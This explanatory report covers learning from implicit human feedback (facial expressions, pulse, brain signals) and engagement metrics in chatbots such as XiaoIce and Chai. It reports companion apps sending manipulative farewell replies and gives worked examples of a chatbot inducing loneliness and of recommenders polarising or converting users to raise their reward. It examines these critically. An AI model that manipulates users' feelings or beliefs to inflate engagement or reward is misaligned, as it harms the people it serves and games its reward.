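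Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, removed the instruction to teach. They paid 17 people in proportion to the earnings of a simulated taxi and told them only that the study was recording their reactions for research. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. A neural network learned to use people's facial movements, nods and head shakes to estimate which of the three events had just happened.

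Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the faces beside a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the objects from best to worst. Only one did significantly better than chance. The network also beat chance when tested on recordings that the team had held back from its training.

In the live test, ten new people watched a taxi that used their faces to update its estimate of which objects were valuable. With nine of them, it earned more than a taxi driving at random, which is a weak baseline. The taxi also only had to identify the right one of six possible rankings of three objects, which is far less to learn than a system would need to discover what a person wants.

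The team also tested whether the network worked on a new task, a robot sorting cans for recycling. The network ranked eight recordings of the robot fairly well using the averaged reactions of 14 people, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averaging reduces the effect of one person's stray smile. A personal assistant with a single user can't average across people, but it can collect many reactions from that user over time.

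### Heartbeats

When a person is startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse in the fingertip weakens. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, recorded this pulse while four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes. They trained a network to predict the strength of the driver's pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view in front of the car. Then they added the prediction to the reward for a self-driving program:

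reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength.

The task reward might be speed, for example. A weak pulse indicates stress, so the formula gives more reward for situations that would have left a human driver calm. The program can train without anyone wearing a sensor, because the network predicts the pulse for every new view. The pulse also gives an earlier warning than a crash does. In one recording, a driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit the wall.

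The weight λ balances making progress against staying calm. Suppose driving fast beside a wall has a task reward of 1 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, driving steadily in the open has 0.4 and 0.9, and barely moving has 0 and 0.95.

| λ | Fast beside a wall | Steady in the open | Barely moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (task only) | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | **0.78** | 0.71 |
| 0 (pulse only) | 0.20 | 0.90 | **0.95** |

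McDuff and Kapoor found much the same pattern. They tried three tasks, which rewarded speed, distance travelled and reaching a goal. Intermediate values of λ, such as 0.25, led to faster learning than either reward alone. With a low λ, the car soon learned to avoid collisions, but did so by moving very little. A chatbot rewarded for keeping its user's pulse calm might likewise learn to avoid any subject that matters to the user.

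The predicted pulse also worked better than a reward based on distance from the wall, so the network had probably learned about other dangers too, such as the risk of turning at speed. The evidence comes from only four drivers and one simulated maze, and the main results use a network trained on one driver, though McDuff and Kapoor say the other networks gave similar results.

### Brain signals

Researchers have tried two ways of measuring brain activity from outside the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure small changes in voltage. When a person notices a mistake, including one made by a robot, the recording shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow and oxygen. Its signal arrives five to seven seconds late,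 but movement disrupts it less than it disrupts EEG.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used error-related potentials as a reward. A classifier estimated the probability that a two-second stretch of EEG contained one, and the reward was 1 minus that probability. They added this to ordinary rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past obstacles. For most people the classifier was right 70% to 90% of the time, though for some it did little better than chance.

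| Reward for the robot arm | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% |
| The same, plus EEG | 39% |
| The same, plus hand-designed guidance along the best path | 54% |

Kim and colleagues describe performance with EEG as comparable to performance with hand-designed guidance. That is generous given the 15-point gap, although results varied so much between runs that the true gap is uncertain. The improvement over the first row is clearer.

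However, the EEG came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot do unexpected things, so the recordings can't show what anyone thought of the simulated arm. The study supports the idea that a signal this noisy can guide learning, but it doesn't test whether a robot can learn from EEG what a particular person wants.

A master's thesis on the same experiment, Kim (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, tested three weights for the brain signal, and the highest, 0.7, worked best. The thesis didn't test higher weights, so weighting the signal more heavily may at some point harm the arm's performance, as it did the simulated car's.

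The fNIRS research began by testing whether the signal can be decoded. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or Flappy Bird. They then used classifiers to tell good performance from bad, or to sort it into three levels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. Each range covers the three tasks, both watched and controlled.

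| Whose brain signals the classifier judged | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| People whose other data it had trained on | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| New people | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| New people, after training on a fifth of their data | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The second row matters most for a product, and its scores are roughly at chance. Each new user would need a calibration session, and even then the two-level scores are barely useful. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the research, had reported average scores of 77% and 72% for the same type of classifier, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the researchers process the data.

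In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) then trained a robot using brain recordings from 21 people, and compared all three ways of using the signal. Adding it to the robot's value estimates helped most. Using it to decide which stored attempts to practise gave a modest gain, and adding it to the reward gave little or none. The gains shrank when the team corrupted the decoded signal, which is good evidence that the signal caused them.

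It is too early to conclude that brain signals make poor rewards, because the results may differ only because the methods made adjustments of different sizes. This kind of algorithm moves each value estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus a forecast of later reward. Adding a number to the reward therefore has the same effect as adding it directly to the target.

A bigger limitation is that training the decoder required programs that could already do the task well. The researchers labelled each of the robot's actions as good or bad by comparing it with those programs' choices. A developer who has such a program doesn't need anyone's brain signals to teach the task. The method would be more useful if the labels came from people's own judgements, which Santaniello and colleagues suggest as future work.

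### Judging the work or the person's feelings

Most of these experiments decode how well a machine is doing its task, not whether the person watching is happy, though they are often designed so that the person is happy when the machine does well. Cui and colleagues' observers earned money when the taxi did well, so they had a reason to be pleased by good driving.

A chatbot's users have no such arrangement. The tenant who asked about her deposit was unhappy with the true answer and delighted by the false one. A face-reading system that correctly ranked passengers above parked cars could therefore read her face accurately and still rank the false answer above the true one.

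A few experiments have used people's feelings directly as the reward. Li and colleagues describe a tutoring robot that Gordon and colleagues tested with 34 preschool children over two months. Software estimated each child's valence and engagement from the face, and the reward was a weighted sum of the two. The robot learned to motivate different children in different ways. In a separate project with 40 children, a chess-playing robot chose among ways of showing empathy, and its reward was the change in the child's valence after each one. McDuff and Kapoor mention a drawing program that learned from people's smiles to make sketches that elicited more positive expressions.

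These studies are much closer to an affect-based reward for a chatbot. They show that a system can adapt to expressions, but a tutor also has to teach. If a child smiles at a joke during a spelling lesson, the robot receives a reward even though the child may still be unable to spell.

### Whether readings reveal feelings

Rewarding a smile assumes that smiles indicate pleasure, but Cui and colleagues note that a smile can also mean encouragement, amusement or frustration. Psychologists disagree about how much any expression reveals. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise appeared in the face with even moderate reliability. Raters also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

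*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people in a small-scale society in northern Tanzania perceive emotions in faces according to a universal code, and concludes that people learn from their culture how to interpret a face. If so, a detector trained in one country could misread people in another.

There is also evidence on the other side. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. The actors' faces were posed, and posed faces may be a poor guide to spontaneous reactions like these.

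These findings can be reconciled, because a link between faces and feelings can be real across tens of thousands of videos and still be a weak guide to one person at one moment. Context supplies much of the information that a face lacks. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, argue that people express emotions with the whole body and in response to a situation, so a camera that records only a face misses a good deal.

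Heart rate raises a different problem because it tracks arousal but gives little information about valence. A pounding heart on a first date may mean terror, delight or both. In a maze full of walls, danger is the most likely explanation, so confusing fear with delight does little damage, but it could do a lot in conversation. A companion chatbot rewarded for calm would steer its user away from joy as well as fear, and one rewarded for excitement could earn its reward by alarming her.

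### What an imperfect detector does to learning

Suppose a detector looks for displeasure, which is present 10% of the time. It catches 80% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 80% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 moments it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User displeased | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| User not displeased | 180 | 720 | 900 |
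| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms (31%) are right. The detector is reasonably accurate, but displeasure is rare, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a true one. A product that apologised after every alarm would usually be apologising to someone who wasn't displeased.

Training can tolerate this better, because it averages over many moments. If a fraction *d* of moments are displeasing, the alarm rate is

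0.8d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.2 + 0.6d.

At the usual displeasure rate of 10%, the alarm rate is 26%. If a chatbot picks up an irritating habit that doubles displeasure to 20%, the alarm rate rises to 32%. That is an increase of 6 points rather than 10, but it is still in the right direction, so with enough data the chatbot would learn to drop the habit. This may be why the robot arm could learn from an error detector that was often wrong.

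The averaging works only if the errors are equally common whatever the system does. Suppose the chatbot is a tutor, and hard exercises make pupils frown in concentration. Real displeasure stays at 10%, but false alarms rise from 20% to 30% of the remaining moments. The alarm rate is now 8% + 27% = 35%, so training would penalise hard exercises more than the irritating habit. Collecting more data would make the measured rate more precise but would not remove the bias. Similar bias could arise between groups of people if the detector reads some faces less accurately than others.

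### Feedback that people can't withhold

Kim and colleagues count it as an advantage that error-related potentials are involuntary, since people can give feedback without interrupting what they are doing. But involuntary feedback is also harder to withhold. A user who distrusts a company can stop tapping the heart icon and keep using the chatbot. If the company measures her pulse instead, she can withhold feedback only by removing the sensor or leaving.

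Consent is harder too, because a person can't know in advance what her body will reveal. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without permission, then use them to infer beliefs about sensitive topics or make the messages more persuasive. Some laws already limit emotion recognition. Even an honest developer faces a conflict between informing people and collecting natural reactions, because telling people exactly how a system uses their expressions can change those expressions, as it did in the museum.

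A system could also learn to change the measured signal without helping the person. Distracting a worried user might lower her pulse as much as solving her problem would. Any proxy can have this problem, but a user who notices it can give a chatbot a thumbs-down, whereas a system trained on her pulse may still be rewarded for distracting her after she notices. This risk is an extrapolation from how reward learning works, since the pulse and brain experiments trained simulated cars and robots, not products that learned from their own users.

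There is still a serious case for using these signals. Someone who gives a polite thumbs-up may have felt uneasy. A passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to complain each time it passes too close to a lorry, but her pulse might show her discomfort. Brain signals could also let people who can't speak or move give feedback, which is one of Santaniello and colleagues' main reasons for studying them.

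Advocates can also argue that involuntary signals are harder to fake, which is plausible for error-related potentials but much less so for faces. Cui and colleagues worry that people who know a robot is adapting to their expressions will fake expressions to control it. Resistance to faking helps stop users from manipulating the system, but it does not protect them from a system that has learned how to produce the reaction it is rewarded for.

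## Conversation length and return visits as reward in chatbots

A developer without ratings or sensors can still see whether a user sends another message and comes back the next day. Irvine and colleagues used this evidence at Chai, assuming that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often.

People also stay for other reasons. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether a mole on his arm is cancer. The chatbot says it is probably harmless, and he feels better for an hour, then asks again in different words. By the end of the week he has sent 80 messages. A woman with nobody else to talk to could send as many, and so could a customer who spent the week trying unsuccessfully to get a refund. In the company's log, all three look like loyal users. If the chatbot had persuaded the man on Monday to see a doctor, he might have sent four messages and never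 returned.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. Its Chinese version had the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. The designers measured its success mainly by conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between the chatbot and a user in one sitting.

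| Generation | Launch | Turns per session | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

"Active users" here means subscribers, so the last column probably overstates how many people were chatting at any one time. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues report 1 to 3 turns for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between people.

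XiaoIce's designers wanted people to form long-term emotional connections with it, and took willingness to spend time with it as a sign of connection. They knew that a chatbot could lengthen conversations with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which can make people less likely to come back. They therefore averaged conversation length over one to six months and millions of users, and also tracked the number of users. They added skills that shorten sessions, such as controlling smart devices, because they expected usefulness to build trust.

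Averaging over months doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who leave drop out of the average. Suppose half the users have sessions of 5 turns and half have sessions of 41, for an average of 23. If the first half quits, the average rises to 41 although nobody's conversations have changed. A drop in the number of users would normally reveal the loss, but in a fast-growing product new users could hide it. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that information systems usually treat turns per session as a short-term signal and sessions per user as the long-term one.

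One of Microsoft's tests casts doubt on the link between turns and emotional connection. The company added a module that detects users' feelings and adapts replies to them, and Zhou and colleagues say that it substantially strengthened people's emotional connections to XiaoIce. During the test, the number of users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but turns per session, the main metric, didn't change significantly. If the module did strengthen the connection, the metric didn't reflect it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the module helped keep the average at 23 turns while new practical skills were pulling it down. That is possible, but it means that the same score can result from very different mixtures of emotional connection and practical use.

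The goal of longer conversations also shaped individual replies. Human labellers scored example replies from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to drive it forward), and XiaoIce learned from these scores to rank candidate replies. Another component changed the subject when a user seemed bored, which added 0.5 turns to the average conversation in a month-long test. In the paper's example, a man writes "Ah! Boring" and later says he is going to bed, but he stays to hear a song and ask about concerts.

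The longest text session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and contained 7,151 turns, about one every 15 seconds. An earlier paper, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), cites such sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value in users' daily lives. Zhou and colleagues also list the session among their achievements, but say they now end sessions after 30 minutes to protect users' health. They warn that people could become addicted to a companion whose personality is better than any human's.

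### Chai's engagement reward

Chai went further than Microsoft by training the reward model that chooses among its chatbot's drafts directly on whether users kept talking. The simplest labels mark only the last reply before the user leaves as a failure. Irvine and colleagues also tried marking the last two, four or eight replies, and two worked best. The labels ignore what the user wrote next, so a reply counts as a success whether the user answers "You always cheer me up" or "Stop calling me that".

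The team also tried two other labels. One counted a reply as bad if the user regenerated it, and the other used ratings of one to four stars.

The researchers ran A/B tests comparing a chatbot with each reward model to the same chatbot without one, usually measuring average conversation length over 12 hours. They also tested the most promising reward models for 30 days, with at least 10,000 people in each group, to measure retention, the share of new users still chatting on a given day.

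With 12 million training examples, the continuation label made conversations 51% longer, compared with 21% for the regeneration label. A small rise in the chance that a user responds to each reply can produce an increase this large. If every reply has a 90% chance of drawing another message, the average conversation contains 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 replies. Raising the chance to 93.3% increases the average to about 15.

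The 30-day test used smaller reward models, and its results are more revealing:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations most but brought the fewest people back. The regeneration label hardly affected length but roughly doubled the gain in retention. A company that uses conversation length to measure loyalty could therefore choose the wrong model even by its own commercial standards. Perhaps people didn't want to repeat some of the longer conversations.

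Other results also suggest that conversation length is a poor measure of feeling. Adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings made no clear difference to length, possibly because 84% of rated replies already had four stars.

According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the paper's results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The text also contains unfinished notes, with "X%" in place of some results. Even so, the large samples and random assignment are convincing evidence that the method lengthened conversations and raised retention.

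Irvine and colleagues didn't measure loneliness, mood, sleep, spending or whether users were glad they had stayed. They also left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the average, because a few very long ones would have made it unstable. But on one day in October 2022, about 6,400 of Chai's 531,044 conversations (1.2%) had more than 500 messages, and any sign of compulsive use would probably have been in those conversations.

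*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, has similar aims. It measures a chatbot's quality by retention and by engagement, which it calls the "main objective function". To compare two models, it divides the share of one model's users who are still using the app on a given day by the same share for the other model. If 12% of the first group and 10% of the second return on day 30, the ratio is 1.2. The ratio does not account for why users returned.

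Meta also learns from whether users continue a conversation, though less directly. Nie and colleagues picked example replies partly by predicting whether a user would answer an AI character within ten minutes. Their A/B tests found gains of up to 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. They describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but define their goal as improving engagement.

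### How companion apps reply to "goodbye"

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

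The researchers then audited six apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app. In the abstract, they call these exchanges "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Two of the researchers classified the replies and almost always agreed.

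| App | Replies classed as manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each received a randomly chosen reply and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The table combines the results with each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

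| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
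| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The abstract reports an increase of up to 14 times, but the ratio is that high because hardly anyone kept writing after a neutral goodbye. Even the strongest tactic added less than a minute and a half to a conversation.

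People who keep talking to a chatbot are not necessarily enjoying it. Questionnaires linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger but not to enjoyment. Angry people wrote more without staying longer, often to tell the chatbot off. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% replied out of politeness. One person told a chatbot that had grabbed their arm, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Under Chai's labels, all these replies would have counted in the chatbot's favour.

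Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more likely to say they would quit, so a company that tracked retention might notice the problem. The "one more thing" reply kept people talking longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that this reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and again didn't increase enjoyment. It could therefore score well on both conversation length and retention.

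It is debatable whether all these replies are manipulative. The most common type in the audit was mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say. The experiments also involved paid strangers who had to say goodbye when told to, and the intention to quit concerned an imaginary app. Someone long attached to a companion chatbot might find its pleas harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore them.

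### Where the clinging comes from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open why chatbots send these clingy replies. A chatbot could have learned to send them from a reward for continued use, or it could be following instructions or imitating the way people talk.

The apps could plausibly have learned manipulative replies from a reward for continuing the conversation, because a hook such as "one more thing" earns a better label than a plain goodbye. But of the five apps that sent such replies, Chai had the lowest rate, and it is the only one whose researchers have published a reward for continuation. This evidence against the reward as the main cause is not strong, because Chai may have changed its system between 2023 and the audit, and a company that publishes nothing could be using a stronger reward.

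Written instructions could come from the company or from users. A company can tell its chatbot to keep every conversation going. XiaoIce's designers wrote stock lines, such as "let us talk about something else", to keep the conversation from ending when the chatbot had no good answer. On Character.AI, users create the characters. The researchers picked popular characters at random on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, so a reply in which the character grabs the user's arm may come from a character that someone wrote as a possessive boyfriend.

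A chatbot could learn to protest at goodbyes by imitating its training text, without any reward or instruction to do so, because people protest at goodbyes, especially in fiction. Chai trained its chatbot on novels and other literature after finding that ordinary dialogue produced bland replies.

One of XiaoIce's published conversations shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. A woman waiting for a late train says she is exhausted and wishes XiaoIce good night. It replies, "But I am not sleepy yet." She admits that she isn't either, and they talk for more than thirty turns, partly about love and loneliness. The reply could be imitation, since XiaoIce took 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. It also fits the affectionate persona the designers wrote, and it is the kind of reply their ranking system favoured. It also isn't obvious that XiaoIce should have let her end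 the conversation. Zhou and colleagues say the conversation helped her regain her confidence after a break-up, though this is the designers' own interpretation.

The causes can also work together. Suppose imitation makes 10% of a chatbot's drafts clingy, and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest. With four drafts per reply, the chance that at least one is clingy is 1 − 0.9⁴, so the user sees a clingy reply 34% of the time. With 16 drafts, the figure is 81%, so the reward has turned a rare habit learned by imitation into the usual behaviour.

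An app's owner could separate the effects of the reward model and the character's instructions by sending the chatbot the same farewells with the reward model switched off, then with the instructions removed. Comparing different apps is much less informative. The companion app Flourish avoids these replies, but it differs from the others in too many ways for a comparison to show how.

| Company | Documented | Suspected or alleged |
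|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (XiaoIce) | It designed the chatbot for more turns per session, and wrote lines to keep conversations going | That this made XiaoIce cling at goodbyes (nobody has tested it) |
| Chai | It used a reward model trained on continuation; the audit found some manipulative farewells | That the reward caused them |
| Meta | It used predicted continuation to help choose training examples, and engagement to judge new models | That its characters cling (the audit didn't cover them) |
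| Replika, Character.AI, Talkie, PolyBuzz | The audit found manipulative farewells | That the companies trained or instructed their chatbots to send them |

De Freitas and colleagues suspect AI companion companies of building in such tactics because longer use brings in more money, but the audit doesn't show that any company acted on this motive. Legal disputes involving Character.AI include wider allegations.

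### Revenue and statements about time spent

How much a company gains from longer conversations depends on how it charges. Advertising brings in more money the longer people stay, because they see more adverts. At the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras. Chai had also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, so a reply that kept them talking brought them closer to having to stop or pay. A flat subscription gives a company a weaker reason to prolong each conversation, since every extra message uses computing power, but a strong reason to make people feel that they can't cancel.

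OpenAI, which sells subscriptions, says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by how long people use it. The company says it cares more about whether users did what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

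Return visits are a better measure than conversation length for users who get a quick answer and leave. But they still measure engagement, so a man who asks a chatbot about his mole every day would count as a success. So would a tenant who comes back furious because the chatbot wrongly told her she would get her deposit back.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says a *New York Times* investigation found that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT specifically to increase how much people interacted with it. This appears to contradict the company's statement. However, the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries for the *Times* article talked about return visits. OpenAI could have pursued those without rewarding time spent, so its denial may be accurate but narrower than a reader would assume. OpenAI also made the statement after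 it had withdrawn the April 2025 update and, by its own account, changed how it used feedback.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. Alongside the statement, it introduced reminders that interrupt long sessions to suggest a break, which a company trying to maximise minutes would be unlikely to add. OpenAI doesn't say in the statement how often the reminders appear or whether people who see them stop. The example it shows has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither is labelled as a way to end the session.

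## Why optimising for feelings can find manipulation

A chatbot can score higher on a reward based on users' feelings by serving them better. If some moods or beliefs make people easier to please, it can also score higher by inducing those moods or beliefs. Training reinforces both behaviours because both produce the same hearts, smiles and extra messages.

### The user's mood as part of the problem

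Let *s* stand for the user's state, which includes her mood and beliefs as well as what she has asked. Let *a* stand for the chatbot's reply, and r(s, a) for the reward that this reply earns from a user in that state. Reinforcement learning searches for the way of replying that maximises the average of

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_(H−1), a_(H−1)).

The horizon, *H*, is the number of replies whose rewards count. Each reply affects the user's next state, so the first reply influences every later reward as well as its own. A reply can therefore increase the total reward solely through its effect on the user.

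Suppose a contented woman is chatting to a companion chatbot. A friendly reply earns the chatbot a reward of 0.5 from a contented user and 0.9 from a lonely one, who is more grateful for the company. If the chatbot remarks that her friends never seem to have time for her, it earns only 0.3, but she is lonely for the rest of the conversation.

| Replies that count (H) | Total if every reply is friendly | Total if the remark comes first |
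|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 17.4 |

With a horizon of one, the best choice is to be friendly, but with a horizon of two or more, it is to make her lonely and then comfort her.

If the chatbot makes such a remark by chance during training and the conversation earns a higher total score, the remark becomes more common. This can happen without the chatbot understanding loneliness or intending anything. When researchers say a system has an "incentive" to manipulate, they mean only that manipulating would raise its score.

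### Recommenders that change their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* how rewarding only the user's next reaction can fail to prevent manipulation. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if the training method would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the system actually adopts it. Short-sighted training can hide an incentive that is still present, and a harmless-looking change to the training may later reveal it.

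The test was a game that a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary programs of this kind almost never did.

The researchers then added an outer training loop that ran many copies of the program side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored well and were copied more often. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each copy still learned only from the current round.

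Cooperation is harmless in this game, but in a news recommender the same kind of investment could mean changing the audience. Krueger and colleagues simulated a recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. It could raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. In the simulation, showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and people who disliked the top article used the service less. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster.

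Repeated A/B tests, like those run by Meta's character team, could act as a similar outer loop. Even if each version learned only from immediate reactions, choosing between versions based on a week of use could favour those that made people more dependent. Krueger and colleagues didn't study selection by hand, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A recommender that optimises for long-term engagement can learn to change users' preferences without an outer training loop. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes click more. In their simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement made users' preferences converge on a single spot. A short-sighted one pushed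 preferences towards the same spot, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, used to approximate having no recommender, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the opposite way. The short-sighted recommender's effect shows that a system can change people considerably even when its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a test for when a recommender exploits its influence on users. The recommender is exploiting what the paper calls user tampering if the same training would have taught it to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

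A simulated recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. The simulation also made users more partisan when they saw posts from the other side, an effect that some research on social media has found.

The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist content and recorded their clicks. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. For the rest of the session, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them changed their preferences.

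Rough figures show why this strategy can increase clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the maximum in the simulation. Thirty left-wing posts would have got 12 clicks on average, while eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones would get 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3. With these figures, the strategy needs at least 15 posts to get more clicks than showing only left-wing posts, so a recommender with a shorter horizon would never learn it.

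In the actual simulation the advantage was much smaller. A crude rule, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the most clicks, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training still settled on the polarising strategy in every run. The small advantage is also mildly encouraging, because it suggests a company might avoid the strategy without losing much engagement.

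All three studies used simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance how recommendations would change them. The studies show that training will use such an influence if it exists, but they can't show how strong it is in real life. The experiments on real social media feeds found only weak evidence of lasting changes in how people felt.

### Which version of the user should judge

If a system can change what people want, its designers need to decide which version of a person should judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this question by letting the reward function depend on the user's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions.

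Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure earns −100. But that exposure makes him a believer, so each later one earns +100. If doing nothing earns 0, the total from exposing him equals that after two steps and exceeds it from the third. A system that maximises the sum of his momentary ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

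The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them. No behaviour is best by both standards, and the mathematics can't determine which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe a physiotherapy app that uses repeated reminders to get a reluctant patient to do exercises she later values. Most people would approve of the app and not of Bob's conversion, but they would be relying on a judgement about legitimate influence that isn't in the formula.

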